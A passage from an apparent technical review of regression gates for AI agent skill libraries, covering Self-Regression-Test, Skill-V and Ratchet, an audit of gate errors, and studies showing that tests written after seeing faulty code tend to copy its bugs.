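| Share of old tasks | 86% | 14% |
| Tasks that lost score after an accepted edit | 4.0% | 18% |
| Share of all losses | 58% | 42% |

Tasks not covered by the tests were 4.5 times as likely to drop in score as covered tasks, which is good evidence that the tests protect the behaviour they target. Some of the difference may arise because uncovered tasks are more unusual and easier to break.

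However, the bound assumes that covered tasks lose nothing, when they accounted for more than half of the losses. A task's similarity to a tested one is only a weak guarantee that an edit won't break it. For example, requests about late purchases and requests about a stranger's order might both be grouped as refund requests that the agent should hand over to a human. One test about a late purchase would then mark both as covered, but an edit could break only the ownership check, which that test would miss.

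An accepted edit currently lowers the score on about 6 percent of old tasks. Extending the tests to every task without making them more reliable would reduce that only to 4 percent. Code checks failed to prevent a loss 2.5 percent of the time, compared with 7 percent for model judges, so replacing judges with code where possible would also help. In a later audit of its individual decisions, the gate accepted 11 percent of deliberately harmful edits.

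### Keeping the tests up to date

Users' requests change, so tests based on early runs gradually cover less of what a skill does. The system therefore writes a new suite from the stored runs every 50 rounds, but only when no edit is under review, so that the suite doesn't change during a review.

| When the system updates its tests | Coverage | Erosion (points) | Extra running time |
|---|---|---|---|
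| Never | 71% | 10.6 | 11.2% |
| Adds tests but never removes them | 81% | 8.5 | 12.6% |
| Every 10 rounds | 83% | 8.0 | 12.9% |
| Every 50 rounds | 86% | 7.3 | 14.0% |
| After every edit | 89% | 6.9 | 23.5% |

Even the suite that never changed kept erosion far below the 18.7 points measured without a gate. Updating the suite every 10 rounds cost less and covered less than updating it every 50 rounds. This is puzzling, because more frequent updates should cost more, and Yi and colleagues don't explain either result.

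Updating the suite can also remove useful tests. Only 78 percent of the behaviours covered by the first suites still had a test at the end. If a shop received no late refund requests for several months, the new suite might leave them out, and a later edit could then remove the rule for handling them without failing a test. Carrying critical checks over to each new suite raised the share to 91 percent and added only 0.6 points to the running time, which seems worthwhile for a shared library.

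Before adopting a new check, the system runs it on the current version of the skill and discards the check if that version fails. On Lifelong AgentBench, this filter removed 27 of 412 proposed checks, or 6.6 percent, although the study's text gives a figure below 2 percent. The filter stops a badly written check from blocking every later edit. Yi and colleagues say it also prevents the system from treating a silent regression as correct behaviour.

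But the filter can make a missed regression permanent. Suppose a faulty edit gets through and the refund agent starts granting late refund requests. A correct new check would require the agent to hand over those requests. The current version would fail that check, so the system would discard it, even though it could have revealed the problem. Sending discarded checks to a person would guard against this and take little work, since there are 27 discarded checks for every 100 updates.

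When two checks contradict each other, the critical one takes priority, or if that doesn't settle the conflict, the one based on the more recent version. If neither rule settles it, the system suspends both checks until a person decides.

### When an old mistake becomes a test

The outcome checks are only as reliable as the verdicts on past runs. If the shop had recorded the old skill's mistaken €200 refund as a success, the gate could block the edit that corrects it.

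To measure this problem, Yi and colleagues took 60 skills with known bugs, recorded their wrong outputs as successes and then proposed the correct fix. The gate blocked 31 percent of the fixes. In 9 percent of cases, the repair step restored the buggy behaviour because the tests required it.

An added rule removes an outcome check if it contradicts an edit whose answer matches the known correct answer. With this rule, the share of fixes that the gate blocked fell to 8 percent, and the repair step undid only 2 percent. The rule made little difference to harmful edits. The gate missed 12 percent of them with the rule and 11 percent without it.

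This remedy needs an outside source of correct answers, because the rule for removing bad checks compares the checks with those answers. Lifelong AgentBench has a program that checks results, SealQA has reference answers, and OfficeQA Pro uses a model judge. The shop could get correct answers by having staff recalculate a sample of refunds from the written policy.

### New skills skip the gate

When two skills are merged, the merged version has to pass both test suites. When a skill is deleted, the remaining library has to pass the deleted skill's tests. The gate immediately rejected 15 percent of proposed merges and 20 percent of deletions, compared with 10 percent of edits.

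Deletions deserve this attention because a library with limited room can lose abilities without anyone editing a skill. Yu and colleagues tested such a library on mathematics problems, where each new skill could replace the least-used old one. After the agent moved from algebra to geometry and then to number theory, it scored 82.6 percent on algebra, compared with 84.4 percent when CPE merged related skills and protected useful ones.

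New skills made up 18 percent of all proposals, and the gate accepted every one. Yi and colleagues reason that a new skill has no past runs to build tests from, so it gets its first suite at the next update, up to 50 rounds later. But a new skill can still draw requests away from older ones. The gate could check for this by running the tests of similar skills with the new one in the library, much as it already does for deletions.

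Testing skills one at a time can also miss problems that arise when an agent uses them together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied skills trained into a model's parameters. A test of each skill alone would have accepted 70 of 72 trained versions, yet every ordered pair interfered when the model had to apply both skills in one call. These results may not carry over to skills written as text, but they are a reason to test common combinations. In their experiments, Yi and colleagues found that separate suites missed some regressions when two or more related skills changed at once.

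### Skill-V: revising a skill's rules

*Skill-V* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, October 2026) also checks edits against past runs, but it doesn't run the agent again. It stores each skill with rules that code can check against the record of a run. The rules state when the skill applies, which steps the agent must take and which it must avoid. A run passes if it meets at least 70 percent of the weighted rules and breaks none of the mandatory ones.

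The system then compares this verdict with whether the task succeeded. The rules may be too loose if a run passes them but the task fails, or too strict if a run breaks them but the task succeeds. In either case, a model can propose a revision to the skill.

One household skill told the agent to count the objects it still had to collect. Its rules passed a run in which the agent collected only one of two objects, so the revision added a count of distinct objects. Another skill told the agent not to repeat actions, and its rules treated two identical actions in a row as a loop. A successful run broke this rule, so the revision raised the limit to three.

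The gate replays the old and new rules on the same recorded runs and accepts a revision only if it meets three conditions:

- The rules disagree with the real outcomes no more often than before.
- They fail no larger a share of successful runs.
- Their balanced accuracy, which is the average of their accuracy on successful runs and on failed ones, is no lower.

The revision must also keep protected statements about the skill's purpose word for word. For the refund skill, one such statement might be that the agent must never pay a refund on another customer's order. The editor could then change how the agent checks ownership but couldn't delete the requirement, so this rule directly guards against the fault in the refund edit.

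The replay shows whether the new rules describe successful runs better, but it can't show whether the agent does better with the new skill. A revision may change the instructions as well as the rules, and old runs contain no evidence of how the agent would follow new instructions. The conditions also only compare the new rules with the old ones. The revised rule on repeated actions still failed two thirds of the successful runs used to check it, but the gate accepted it because the old rule was worse.

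In an experiment on household tasks, the library grew from 55 entries to 205 while the gate accepted ten revisions, and the agent succeeded on 95.3 percent of tasks. Without the gate, the system accepted 46 revisions, nine of which made the rules agree less with past outcomes, and the agent succeeded on 75.0 percent of tasks.

This comparison is weaker than the 20-point gap suggests. The scores match 61 and 48 successes on 64 tasks, a difference too large for the choice of tasks to explain. But the agent's model was also learning during the experiment, and Ma and colleagues don't report repeated training runs. An agent that gained new skills but never revised any scored 68.8 percent. Ten revisions in a library of 205 entries are unlikely to explain the whole gain of 26.5 points over that agent, so differences between training runs may account for part of it.

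New skills bypass the gate in Skill-V too, and the agent can use them before they have any rules that code can check. The system never deletes a skill, so it can only narrow the use of a bad one. Relying on past runs also causes problems when the task changes. If the shop extended its refund window from 30 to 60 days, old runs would count against a correct revision. *When Skills Fail to Compose* adds that this kind of replay would need to include combinations with other skills, including ones the edited skill has not yet been used with.

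### Ratchet: removing skills after use

*Ratchet* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, May 2026) adds new skills to the library after checking their format and checking for duplicates, and removes skills that perform badly in use. It is meant to prevent a problem its developers call library drift. According to *Library Drift*, also by Zhang, Cui and colleagues, when a library only grows, the agent has more trouble finding the right skill and is more likely to use a wrong one.

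The system calculates a score for each skill:

(successes − failures) / number of uses.

Once a skill has at least 100 uses, the system retires it if the score is −0.10 or lower, which means a success rate of 45 percent or less. It also limits the library to 50 active skills and removes the lowest-scoring one when it needs room. If the agent's overall score stays more than 10 points below its best for five rounds in a row, the system restores the library from its best round.

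On a set of difficult programming tasks, the agent solved 25.8 percent at the start and averaged 58.4 percent over the last ten of 100 rounds. A version that never gave the agent any skills showed almost no change. Another version used a stricter threshold and retired skills after only 20 uses, which is too few to tell a bad skill from one that did poorly by chance. It ended with only two active skills, and the agent did slightly worse than at the start.

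Zhang and colleagues conclude that retiring skills is essential, but none of their eight variants turns retirement off. The experiment shows that retiring skills too quickly is harmful, but not how much the normal rule helps. Doubling the limit on active skills to 100 barely changed the average gain.

The paper also shows that, under its assumptions, the agent's expected success rate can't fall more than 35 percentage points below its rate without skills. That rate was only about 26 percent on the programming tasks, so the lower limit there is below zero, which any success rate would satisfy.

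The derivation also assumes that a skill's score measures how much the skill changes the success rate, but it measures the success rate itself. So a skill that raises the rate from 20 to 40 percent on hard tasks would be retired, while one that lowers it from 90 to 60 percent on easy tasks would stay. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the score shows correlation, not causation. Comparing runs with and without the skill on similar tasks would measure its effect better.

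If nine in ten requests to the refund skill are ordinary returns, the skill still succeeds about 90 percent of the time after the faulty edit, and Ratchet would never retire it. A skill that fails more often eventually reaches the threshold, but only after at least 55 failed tasks. Those failures do little harm in programming exercises, but each failure of a refund skill may be a payment that the shop can't recover.

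## An audit of 600 skill edits: what the gate caught and missed

The retention and adaptation scores for Self-Regression-Test combine the gate's good decisions with its bad ones. To count the two kinds of error separately, Yi and colleagues ran the gate on 600 edits with known effects, half harmful and half harmless or useful. It missed 11 percent of the harmful edits and blocked 8 percent of the others. The gate generally did worse when they tried it on edits that agents had proposed, on kinds of fault outside the audit, and on the history of a public skill repository.

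### The edits and their labels

All 600 edits changed skills used on Lifelong AgentBench. Of the harmful ones, 108 narrowed a skill's trigger to the task that prompted the edit, 96 replaced a tool with one that looks equivalent but behaves differently, and 96 dropped a helper script that the skill needed. Of the good ones, 104 reorganised a skill without changing its behaviour, 92 fixed a bug, and 104 replaced a tool with a true equivalent. A gate can't do well through caution alone, because rejecting every tool replacement would stop 96 harmful edits but also block 104 good ones.

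When a program could check a task's result, code assigned the label. Otherwise, two judges labelled each edit independently. They disagreed in 11.7 percent of cases, and a person settled those. None of these edits had been given to the test writer or the repair step beforehand.

Yi and colleagues don't make clear whether the first two judges were people or models. If they were models, they may have made some of the same mistakes as the gate's judges, and the audit would then understate the gate's errors. Yi and colleagues counted cases without a clear right answer, such as a list with no fixed order, as ambiguous rather than as regressions. That is fair to the gate, but it removes some of the hardest decisions.

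Planted faults like these resemble changes that people make to real skills. In *Agent Skill Evolution*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took rules that maintainers had deleted from public skills and wrote requests that needed them. On each of eight models, deleting a rule lowered compliance with it by 27 to 33 percentage points. Some deletions were deliberate, because a newer rule had replaced the old one, but the result is good evidence that losing one line can change what a model does.

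### Error rates and F1

The table compares the full gate with three simpler methods on the same edits. In the one-time check, a model receives the old and new versions of the skill, along with eight past runs, and judges the edit once. This check has the same computing budget as the full gate but keeps no tests and makes no repairs.

| Method | Harmful edits missed | Good edits blocked | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
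| Rerun old tasks, without written checks | 24% | 18% | 0.78 |
| One-time check | 21% | 16% | 0.81 |
| Gate with outcome checks only | 20% | 13% | 0.83 |
| Full gate | 11% | 8% | 0.90 |

F1 combines two measures of how well a method detects harmful edits. Precision is the share of rejected edits that were harmful, and recall is the share of harmful edits that the method rejected. Then

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

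The full gate stopped 267 of the 300 harmful edits and 24 of the 300 good ones. Its precision was 0.92 (267/291), its recall was 0.89 (267/300), and its F1 was 0.90. The one-time check stopped 237 harmful edits and 48 good ones, which gives an F1 of 0.81.

The full gate made about half as many errors of each kind as the one-time check. If 20 of every 100 proposed edits are harmful, as in the earlier example, the full gate would save about two harmful edits and 74 good ones. About 3 percent of the saved edits would then be harmful, compared with about 6 percent under the one-time check.

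Most of the improvement comes from checking how the agent reached its answer. With outcome checks alone, the gate missed nearly as many harmful edits as the one-time check did. The panel of judges helped less: the gate missed 14 percent of harmful edits with a single vote from Claude Opus 4.7, 12 percent with five votes, and 11 percent with the default panel from three model families. The panel's verdicts matched people's on 86 percent of 400 audit items.

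Users can also make the gate stricter by lowering the share of critical failures at which it rejects an edit without a repair attempt.

| Critical failures that trigger immediate rejection | Harmful edits missed | Good edits blocked |
|---|---|---|
| More than 30% of tests | 8% | 13% |
| More than 40% | 9% | 10% |
| More than 50% (default) | 11% | 8% |
| More than 60% | 14% | 6% |
| More than 70% | 17% | 5% |

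If a fifth of the proposed edits are harmful, the strictest setting is better than the default once a missed regression does about seven times as much harm as a false rollback. A shop might well choose the strictest setting for a refund skill, since it can propose a blocked edit again but may never recover a wrong payment.

Small differences in this table deserve some caution. With eight tests, the 50 and 60 percent settings should behave identically because both require at least five critical failures, but their reported rates of missed regressions differ by three points.

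### Which edits the gate got wrong

The counts below follow from the published rates.

| Type of edit | Edits | Wrong decisions | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed trigger | 108 | 15 | 14% |
| False tool equivalent | 96 | 10 | 10% |
| Removed helper | 96 | 8 | 8% |
| Reorganised skill | 104 | 9 | 9% |
| Bug fix | 92 | 5 | 5% |
| True tool equivalent | 104 | 10 | 10% |

Edits that narrowed a skill's trigger were the hardest to catch. One edit restricted the trigger to a single customer's ID. None of the eight stored tests involved another customer, so the agent gave the same answers as before and every check passed. The gate saved the edit, and the skill stopped applying to other customers.

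With 12 tests instead of eight, the gate caught this edit, and the share of narrowed triggers it missed fell from 14 to 9 percent. If all tests were independent and equally likely to find the fault, the share would have fallen to about 5 percent. The smaller drop suggests that the extra tests partly repeated the existing ones. Requiring at least one test with a customer, product or file different from the one that prompted the edit might be a more efficient remedy.

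The difference between 14 percent for narrowed triggers and 8 percent for removed helpers could be due to chance, since there were only about 100 edits of each type. But there is good reason to expect a difference, because removing a helper can leave a visible gap in the agent's steps on many requests, while narrowing a trigger changes nothing on the requests that still match.

Trigger edits are also common in practice. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studied 84,200 public skills and analysed the changes to 5,628 of the more active ones. Of those changes, 9.4 percent were meant to improve how agents find a skill. Many of these broaden a trigger, for instance by adding keywords, but a broader trigger can divert requests from another skill.

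People can overlook a narrowed skill too. In the SkillLens user study, some participants kept a revision after it improved one or a few cases, even though a larger group of failures remained. Yan and colleagues warn that such fixes can become tied to the wording or output format of one case.

To test a trigger, the gate has to let the agent decide whether to open the skill, because loading the full instructions directly skips that decision. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, adding a rule made agents take the required action more often, but only about half of that gain remained when the agents chose whether to read the skill.

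The gate's false rollbacks often involved equivalent tools that format their output differently. One edit changed dates from month/day format to the international standard. A judge compared the text literally on one test and failed the edit, although the new format passed the other tests. A check that parsed both dates before comparing them would have avoided this error.

### Edits that agents proposed

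Planted faults may be easier to detect than the ones agents introduce, so Yi and colleagues labelled 150 edits that agents had proposed during the main experiments and found 38 percent harmful. The gate had an F1 of 0.85 and blocked 10 percent of the good edits. The one-time check had an F1 of 0.76 and blocked 18 percent of the good edits.

The fall in F1 from 0.90 to 0.85 is only weak evidence that agents' own edits are harder to judge. With 150 edits, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.79 to 0.90. F1 also depends on how many edits are harmful. If the gate had made errors at the same rates as in the planted audit, its F1 on this sample would have been about 0.88. An F1 of 0.85 with 10 percent false rollbacks implies that the gate missed about one harmful edit in seven.

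The sample contained 60 edits that the gate had saved immediately, 45 that it had sent for repair and 45 that it had rejected. In normal use, the gate saves about three quarters of edits immediately and rejects only 8 percent. Yi and colleagues report an F1 of 0.86 after adjusting for this difference, which is surprisingly high because the adjustment should lower the score. It counts rejected edits, including the correctly rejected ones, about a quarter as much as before, while missed regressions lose less weight or gain some.

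*EvoMoSkill* includes a smaller audit of seven accepted edits to shared skills. It makes 42 comparisons between the old and new versions, across six families of household tasks. Two comparisons showed a loss, of one task each. That is encouraging for a shared library, but an audit of accepted edits can't show how many good edits the gate rejected.

An edit can also pass the tests as worded without preserving the behaviour they are meant to protect. To check for this, Yi and colleagues hid three rewordings of each visible test request during 300 updates. The updated skills passed 96.1 percent of the visible tests and 90.3 percent of the hidden ones. When the gate required an exact match with old answers, the skills passed 97.2 percent of the visible tests but only 71.0 percent of the hidden ones.

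This risk was slightly higher for skills that needed repeated repairs. Skills the gate saved without repair passed 91.8 percent of tests on related groups of requests they had not seen, compared with 85.6 percent for skills that needed three repairs. The repairs may not have caused the difference, because edits that need many repairs may be harder to begin with. For a shared library, it would still be sensible to run a few new tests after the last repair.

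### Several skills edited together

The standard gate tests each skill separately, so it can approve two edits that fail only when combined. Yi and colleagues created 180 cases in which agents edited two skills in the same round and both skills used the same helper script. They compared three ways of deciding whether to accept the edits.

| Method | Both skills still work | One broken | Both broken |
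|---|---|---|---|
| Test each skill separately | 71.2% | 19.9% | 8.9% |
| Admit one edit, then check the second against the first skill's tests | 75.4% | 18.7% | 5.9% |
| Add a joint check after both edits | 81.6% | 15.3% | 3.1% |

After both edits are in place, the joint check runs requests that use the shared helper and undoes the round if any result gets worse. It caught 71 percent of the regressions between skills that the separate tests had missed. At least one skill was still broken in 18 percent of cases, down from 29 percent. Some of the remaining failures probably came from a single edit rather than the combination.

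The joint check was less effective for other kinds of dependency and for larger groups of skills.

| What the skills share | Skills edited | Missed regressions caught by the joint check | Added running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper script | 2 | 71% | 2.3 points |
| Tool definition | 2 | 68% | 2.5 points |
| Router | 2 | 64% | 2.7 points |
| Stored memory | 2 | 53% | 3.0 points |
| Mixed | 3 | 58% | 3.6 points |
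| Mixed | 5 | 52% | 4.4 points |

Yi and colleagues attribute the fall from 71 to 52 percent to editing more skills. Part of the fall probably comes from the kind of dependency, because the pair at 71 percent shared only a helper, while the groups of five shared various things. The average for the four kinds of pair, 64 percent, is a fairer starting point, and it puts the loss from editing five skills instead of two at about 12 points.

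Memory faults are hard to catch because they may depend on the order of events. For example, an edit might make the refund skill store a customer's preferred payment method in a new format, while another skill can still read only the old one. A test that reads an older record will pass, and the failure appears only when the refund skill writes a new record and the other skill then reads it.

A new or changed skill can also displace another without making any task fail. In *One Skill Too Many* (2026), adding a skill similar to an installed one reduced use of the installed skill by 14 points more than adding an unrelated skill did. Agents completed about as many tasks as before but carried out fewer of the functions that only the original skill provided. Outcome checks can miss this loss, so the gate would need to check the trace to see which skill the agent used.

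*When Skills Fail to Compose* suggests testing ordered pairs of skills and running untested or incompatible pairs in separate calls. The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the library, and the 62 skills in a typical starting library on Lifelong AgentBench already form 3,782 ordered pairs. A gate could instead test only the pairs that share a script, tool or stored record.

### Lasting state and irreversible actions

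Yi and colleagues also planted 180 faults, 60 of each of three kinds absent from the main audit. The gate missed 16 percent of faults in the order of tool calls, 34 percent of faults involving state carried between calls, and 47 percent of faults involving irreversible actions. The last two rates are well above the main audit's 11 percent miss rate, even allowing for the small samples.

The gate misses faults caused by state that persists between requests, because it resets the environment before each test. Suppose an edited refund skill stores the first customer's card and fails to clear it. The first refund goes to the right card, but the second customer's refund goes to that card too. Every test is the first request after a reset, so none reveals the fault. Running requests from two customers in a row without a reset would expose it.

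For irreversible actions, the planted fault made the agent send something to an outside party before validating it. Yi and colleagues point out that a gate can't undo an external action, which is why a missed fault is serious. The gate probably missed so many of these faults because, when a request is valid, the agent sends the same message with or without validation, and an outcome check passes. To catch the fault, the gate needs an invalid request, or a trace check that requires validation to come first.

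Even a better test would only determine whether the skill is saved. A payment system can also enforce rules when the agent acts. For instance, it can block a refund until a separate service has confirmed who owns the order, which protects the shop even if a faulty edit passes the test.

### When the tests are wrong

To see how much damage wrong tests can do, Yi and colleagues reversed the verdict of 10 percent of the checks. The gate then blocked 27 percent of good edits, up from 8 percent, because good edits failed the reversed checks. The share of harmful edits it missed hardly changed, at 12 percent. In another experiment, 10 percent of the checks required exact wording that a harmless edit could change, and the gate blocked 21 percent of good edits.

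False rollbacks rise quickly because one failed check stops an edit. With eight tests, the chance that at least one is reversed is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57 percent. The gate blocked fewer good edits than that, possibly because the repair step changed some of them to satisfy the wrong check. If so, the false rollback rate may understate the damage, since the library would also contain skills altered to satisfy wrong checks.

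The gate normally tries each new check on the current skill, which should remove most reversed checks before they do harm. But this step accepts a wrong check when the skill has the same error, as happened when the earlier experiment recorded bugs as correct history.

Such errors also occurred when nobody had planted them. Yi and colleagues examined 200 edits that the gate had rolled back in the main experiments and found seven valid fixes (3.5 percent) that an incorrect check had blocked. These cases are uncommon, but the blocked fixes are valuable because they correct errors that the library would otherwise keep.

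### Replaying a public repository's history

Yi and colleagues also applied the gate to 204 changes that an open-source project had made to its skills over a year. The median change affected 38 lines. For each change, they built tests only from behaviour recorded before it was made, and noted whether the gate would have saved, repaired or rejected it. They counted a change as harmful if maintainers later reverted or patched the same skill to restore an old behaviour.

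| Gate's decision | Changes | Later fixed | No later fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | 171 | 12 | 159 |
| Repair, then save | 17 | 4 | 13 |
| Reject | 16 | 7 | 9 |
| Total | 204 | 23 | 181 |

Maintainers later fixed seven of the 16 changes that the gate would have rejected (44 percent), compared with 7 percent of those it would have saved. If the gate had picked 16 changes at random, the chance of including at least seven of the 23 that were later fixed would have been less than 1 in 1,000. The gate's decisions therefore identify riskier changes in a real project.

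The gate would have been much less effective as an automatic barrier. It would have let through 12 of the 23 changes that needed a fix, a miss rate of 52 percent. It would have stopped the other 11 only if all four repairs count as successes, and the replay can't show whether those repairs would have removed the faults that maintainers later fixed. More than half of the changes it rejected had no later fix.

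The gate's true miss rate may not be 52 percent. The project had already accepted all 204 changes, so its reviewers may have stopped the obvious regressions, leaving the harder ones. The label would also miss a regression that users put up with and nobody fixed, so some of the nine apparent false rollbacks may have been correct. Changes from late in the year may have had less time to be fixed, although Huang and colleagues found that 83 percent of successive changes to public skills came within a week of each other.

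Commit messages would not reliably replace this label, because they describe what the developer intended. Huang and colleagues ran two security scanners before and after 876 changes meant to improve security. One scanner reported fewer serious warnings after only 15 percent of the changes and more after 13 percent, while the other reported fewer after 11 percent and more after 7 percent. The researchers recommend replaying representative tasks before and after each change to measure its effect.

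A replay like this helps with comparing gates on the same history and deciding which changes people should inspect. The 33 changes that this gate would have repaired or rejected make up 16 percent of the total and include almost half of those that later needed a fix. To learn whether the gate prevents regressions in use, the project would have to let it block some changes and compare the results with those from a similar group of changes that the gate couldn't block. The replay covers only one project, so the rates may differ elsewhere.

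### Showing the tests to human reviewers

A gate could also leave the final decision to a person. Yi and colleagues asked 18 graduate students in software engineering to each judge 60 edits from the audit. The students always saw the diff, which shows the lines the edit changed. Depending on the condition, they also saw three past runs, the generated tests with the gate's saved verdicts, or nothing else.

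| Material | Correct decisions | Good edits flagged as harmful | Harmful edits accepted | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diff only | 54.8% | 24.6% | 18.0% | 95 seconds |
| Diff and three past runs | 67.1% | 15.9% | 12.1% | 83 seconds |
| Diff and generated tests | 84.6% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 61 seconds |

The 67.1 percent figure is the average of the reviewers' accuracy on harmful edits and their accuracy on good ones. With the tests, reviewers were much more accurate, took about a third less time and agreed with each other more often. The reported errors don't account for all the incorrect answers, which suggests that some reviewers were undecided. This would apply to about 24 percent of decisions with the diff alone and 8 percent with the tests. Without those decisions, accuracy still rose from 72 to 92 percent.

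However, reviewers saw the gate's verdicts, and someone who simply copied them would have been right about 90 percent of the time, based on the gate's error rates in the audit. The study therefore can't distinguish reviewers who understood a test from those who trusted its result. It could do so by showing another group the tests without the verdicts, or by reporting how often reviewers corrected the gate's mistakes.

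In an earlier experiment with ordinary code, participants who used tests to clarify what they wanted were also significantly more likely to judge a model's suggestions correctly (*LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation*, 2024). They reported less mental effort but did not finish significantly faster.

Generated tests can direct reviewers towards behaviours the test writer already considered. Yi and colleagues recommend that reviewers also sample requests that no test covers. A reviewer of the skill restricted to one customer would have seen eight passing tests and found the fault only by trying a different customer.

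## Experiments on tests written by the author of the code

A model that misreads a task may write code that gives a wrong answer and a test that expects that answer. The test passes, and the gate saves the mistake. CoEvoSkills tries to prevent this by hiding the skill from the test writer. Experiments on ordinary programs show how much hiding the code helps, because researchers can check the tests against a correct version of each program.

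### How a test copies a bug

Suppose the shop's policy allows returns up to and including day 30, and a model writes this function:

```python
def can_refund(days_since_delivery):
    return days_since_delivery < 30
```

The function wrongly rejects a return on day 30, because the comparison should be `<= 30`. The table shows four tests a model might write for it.

| Test | Result on the faulty function | Result on a correct function |
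|---|---|---|
| Day 10 should get a refund | Pass | Pass |
| Day 30 should not get a refund | Pass | Fail |
| Day 30 should get a refund | Fail | Pass |
| Day 31 should get a refund | Fail | Fail |

A model that reads the code and sees `< 30` may well write the test in the second row. The model picks the right input but takes the expected result from the faulty code. The test would also block a later edit that corrected the function. The test in the third row uses the same input and catches the fault, because its expected result comes from the policy.

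A test writer can repeat the code author's mistake for three reasons. It may see the faulty code and assume it is right. It may share a conversation with the code's author and be influenced by the reasoning that led to the mistake. If it is the same model, it may also misread the policy in the same way, even without seeing the code or the conversation. The remedy for the first cause is to hide the code, for the second to start a new session, and for the third to use another model.

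### Tests written before and after the code

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect of seeing faulty code. They used five models and three benchmarks of Python tasks, which range from short exercises to problems that need external libraries. The models attempted each task ten times. The researchers kept only programs that ran but gave at least one wrong output. They dropped those that failed more than half of the benchmark's own tests, and for each task they chose the remaining program that failed the fewest.

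The models wrote tests for these programs under several conditions. A fault counted as detected only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the benchmark's correct one, as the test in the third row above does. The models could repair tests that didn't compile, but they couldn't change the expected results after seeing a failure.

Tests written from the task description alone detected about 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for tests written after the code. The next table shows how many percentage points each model's detection rate fell when it could see the code.

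| Model | Code shown in a new session | Code earlier in the same conversation | Code shown, with step-by-step reasoning | Code shown, with a self-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.1 | 10.6 | 9.8 | 7.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 15.2 | 13.8 | 14.1 | 16.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 18.2 | 17.7 | 25.8 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | 12.9 | 13.6 | 12.9 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 10.7 | 7.9 | 9.5 | 11.3 |

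All 20 differences are statistically significant. Asking the models to reason before writing tests, or to check their tests afterwards, didn't close the gap. Asking them to summarise the code first didn't help either, and left them 15.5 points behind on average.

Using the same model for the code and the tests can't explain these losses, because each model is compared with itself. Using the same conversation doesn't seem to add much. The average loss was 12.7 points when the code came earlier in the same conversation and 13.2 points when the model saw it in a new session. But Konstantinou and colleagues inserted the faulty program into the conversation as if the model had just written it, without the reasoning that produced it. A real session would include that reasoning, which might bias the test writer more.

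Giving the models the task description as well as the code raised detection by only 1.9 points on average, and the difference wasn't significant for any model. This suggests that when the description and the code disagreed, the models usually followed the code.

On one benchmark, Konstantinou and colleagues replaced the task descriptions with three weaker versions, for example by making the wording less precise. Tests based only on these weaker descriptions still detected 10.6 to 14.0 points more faults than tests based on the original description and the code. This is encouraging for skill libraries, where the written purpose of a skill may be short or imprecise.

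### The inputs were good but the expected results were wrong

Neither the number of tests nor line coverage explains why the tests written from the task description did better. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 4,374 tests from the descriptions alone and 7,789 when it saw the code and checked its own work, yet the larger set detected fewer faults. Line coverage was above 90 percent for every model and condition except one, where it was 83 percent. In the refund example, a single test on any day runs every line of the function, even if the test's expected result is wrong.

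Konstantinou and colleagues also counted how often a test used an input on which the faulty and correct programs gave different outputs, regardless of the result the test expected. Tests written from the task description often did worst on this measure, even though they detected the most faults. This suggests that models that saw the code were at least as good at finding such inputs but more often attached the wrong expected result. The inference is convincing, although the study didn't check the expected results directly.

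Other studies also find that expected results are the harder part of a test. In *Measuring the Influence of Incorrect Code on Test Generation* (2024), Huang, Zhang and colleagues found that when GPT-4 wrote tests for one benchmark from the task description alone, 99.3 percent of its wrong tests had a valid input and an incorrect expected result. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), models received inputs known to trigger each fault and a statement of the intended behaviour. Their test suites still detected at most about 30 percent of the faults, which the researchers had selected for being hard to find.

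This suggests that a gate could let one session see the edited skill when it chooses test inputs, since the edit shows which behaviour may have changed. A separate session could work out the expected results from the shop's policy without seeing the skill. For the refund function, the first session would pick day 30 because of the comparison in the code, and the second would decide what should happen on that day.

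### How far the results apply to a gate

The detection rates of 25 and 14 percent come from faults chosen to be hard to find, so a gate would probably catch a larger share of the mistakes that occur in practice. The gap between the two rates might also be smaller for obvious mistakes, because the code would conflict more clearly with the task description.

Even at these rates, tests written from the task alone would miss most of the faults. If 20 of every 100 new skills contain a fault of this kind, tests written after the code would stop about three of them, while tests written from the task alone would stop five and let the other 15 into the library.

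The study also doesn't report how often the tests would reject a correct program. A test that fails on both versions, like the one for day 31, doesn't count as detecting the fault, but it would still make a gate reject a good edit.

The five models are smaller and cheaper than the strongest models of 2026. Stronger models write fewer faulty programs and may also be more willing to reject code that conflicts with the task. But coding ability alone may not make a model more likely to reject such code. On one benchmark, Huang and colleagues found no strong correlation between how well a model wrote code and how easily faulty code misled it. They tested models from 2024 or earlier, so this is weak evidence about current ones.

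### Evidence that faulty code does less harm

Huang and colleagues tested 11 models on 470 short programming tasks and found a smaller effect on detection. The researchers picked the faulty programs at random instead of looking for subtle faults. The table gives averages over their three benchmarks. A test counts as correct if it passes on the correct program.

| Material given to the test writer | Correct tests | Faulty programs detected |
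|---|---|---|
| Task description | 72% | 69% |
| Task description and correct program | 74% | 78% |
| Task description and faulty program | 47% | 63% |
| Correct program only | 62% | 64% |
| Faulty program only | 47% | 42% |

Adding the faulty program to the task description reduced detection by 6 points, about half the loss in the July 2026 study. The description also helped the models much more than in that study, raising detection from 42 to 63 percent when they were shown the faulty program. The choice of faults may explain much of the difference between the studies. A model can detect that a badly wrong program contradicts the description, but it can easily accept a subtle fault such as `< 30` as correct.

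The share of correct tests fell much further, from 72 to 47 percent. Detection fell less because a set of tests needs only one correct test that fails on the faulty program. But a single wrong test can make a gate block a good edit. When the models worked from the task description, all their tests were correct on only 48 percent of tasks. A gate that required every test to pass would have rejected a correct program on the other 52 percent. Showing the models the correct program didn't help, since all their tests were then correct on 45 percent of tasks.

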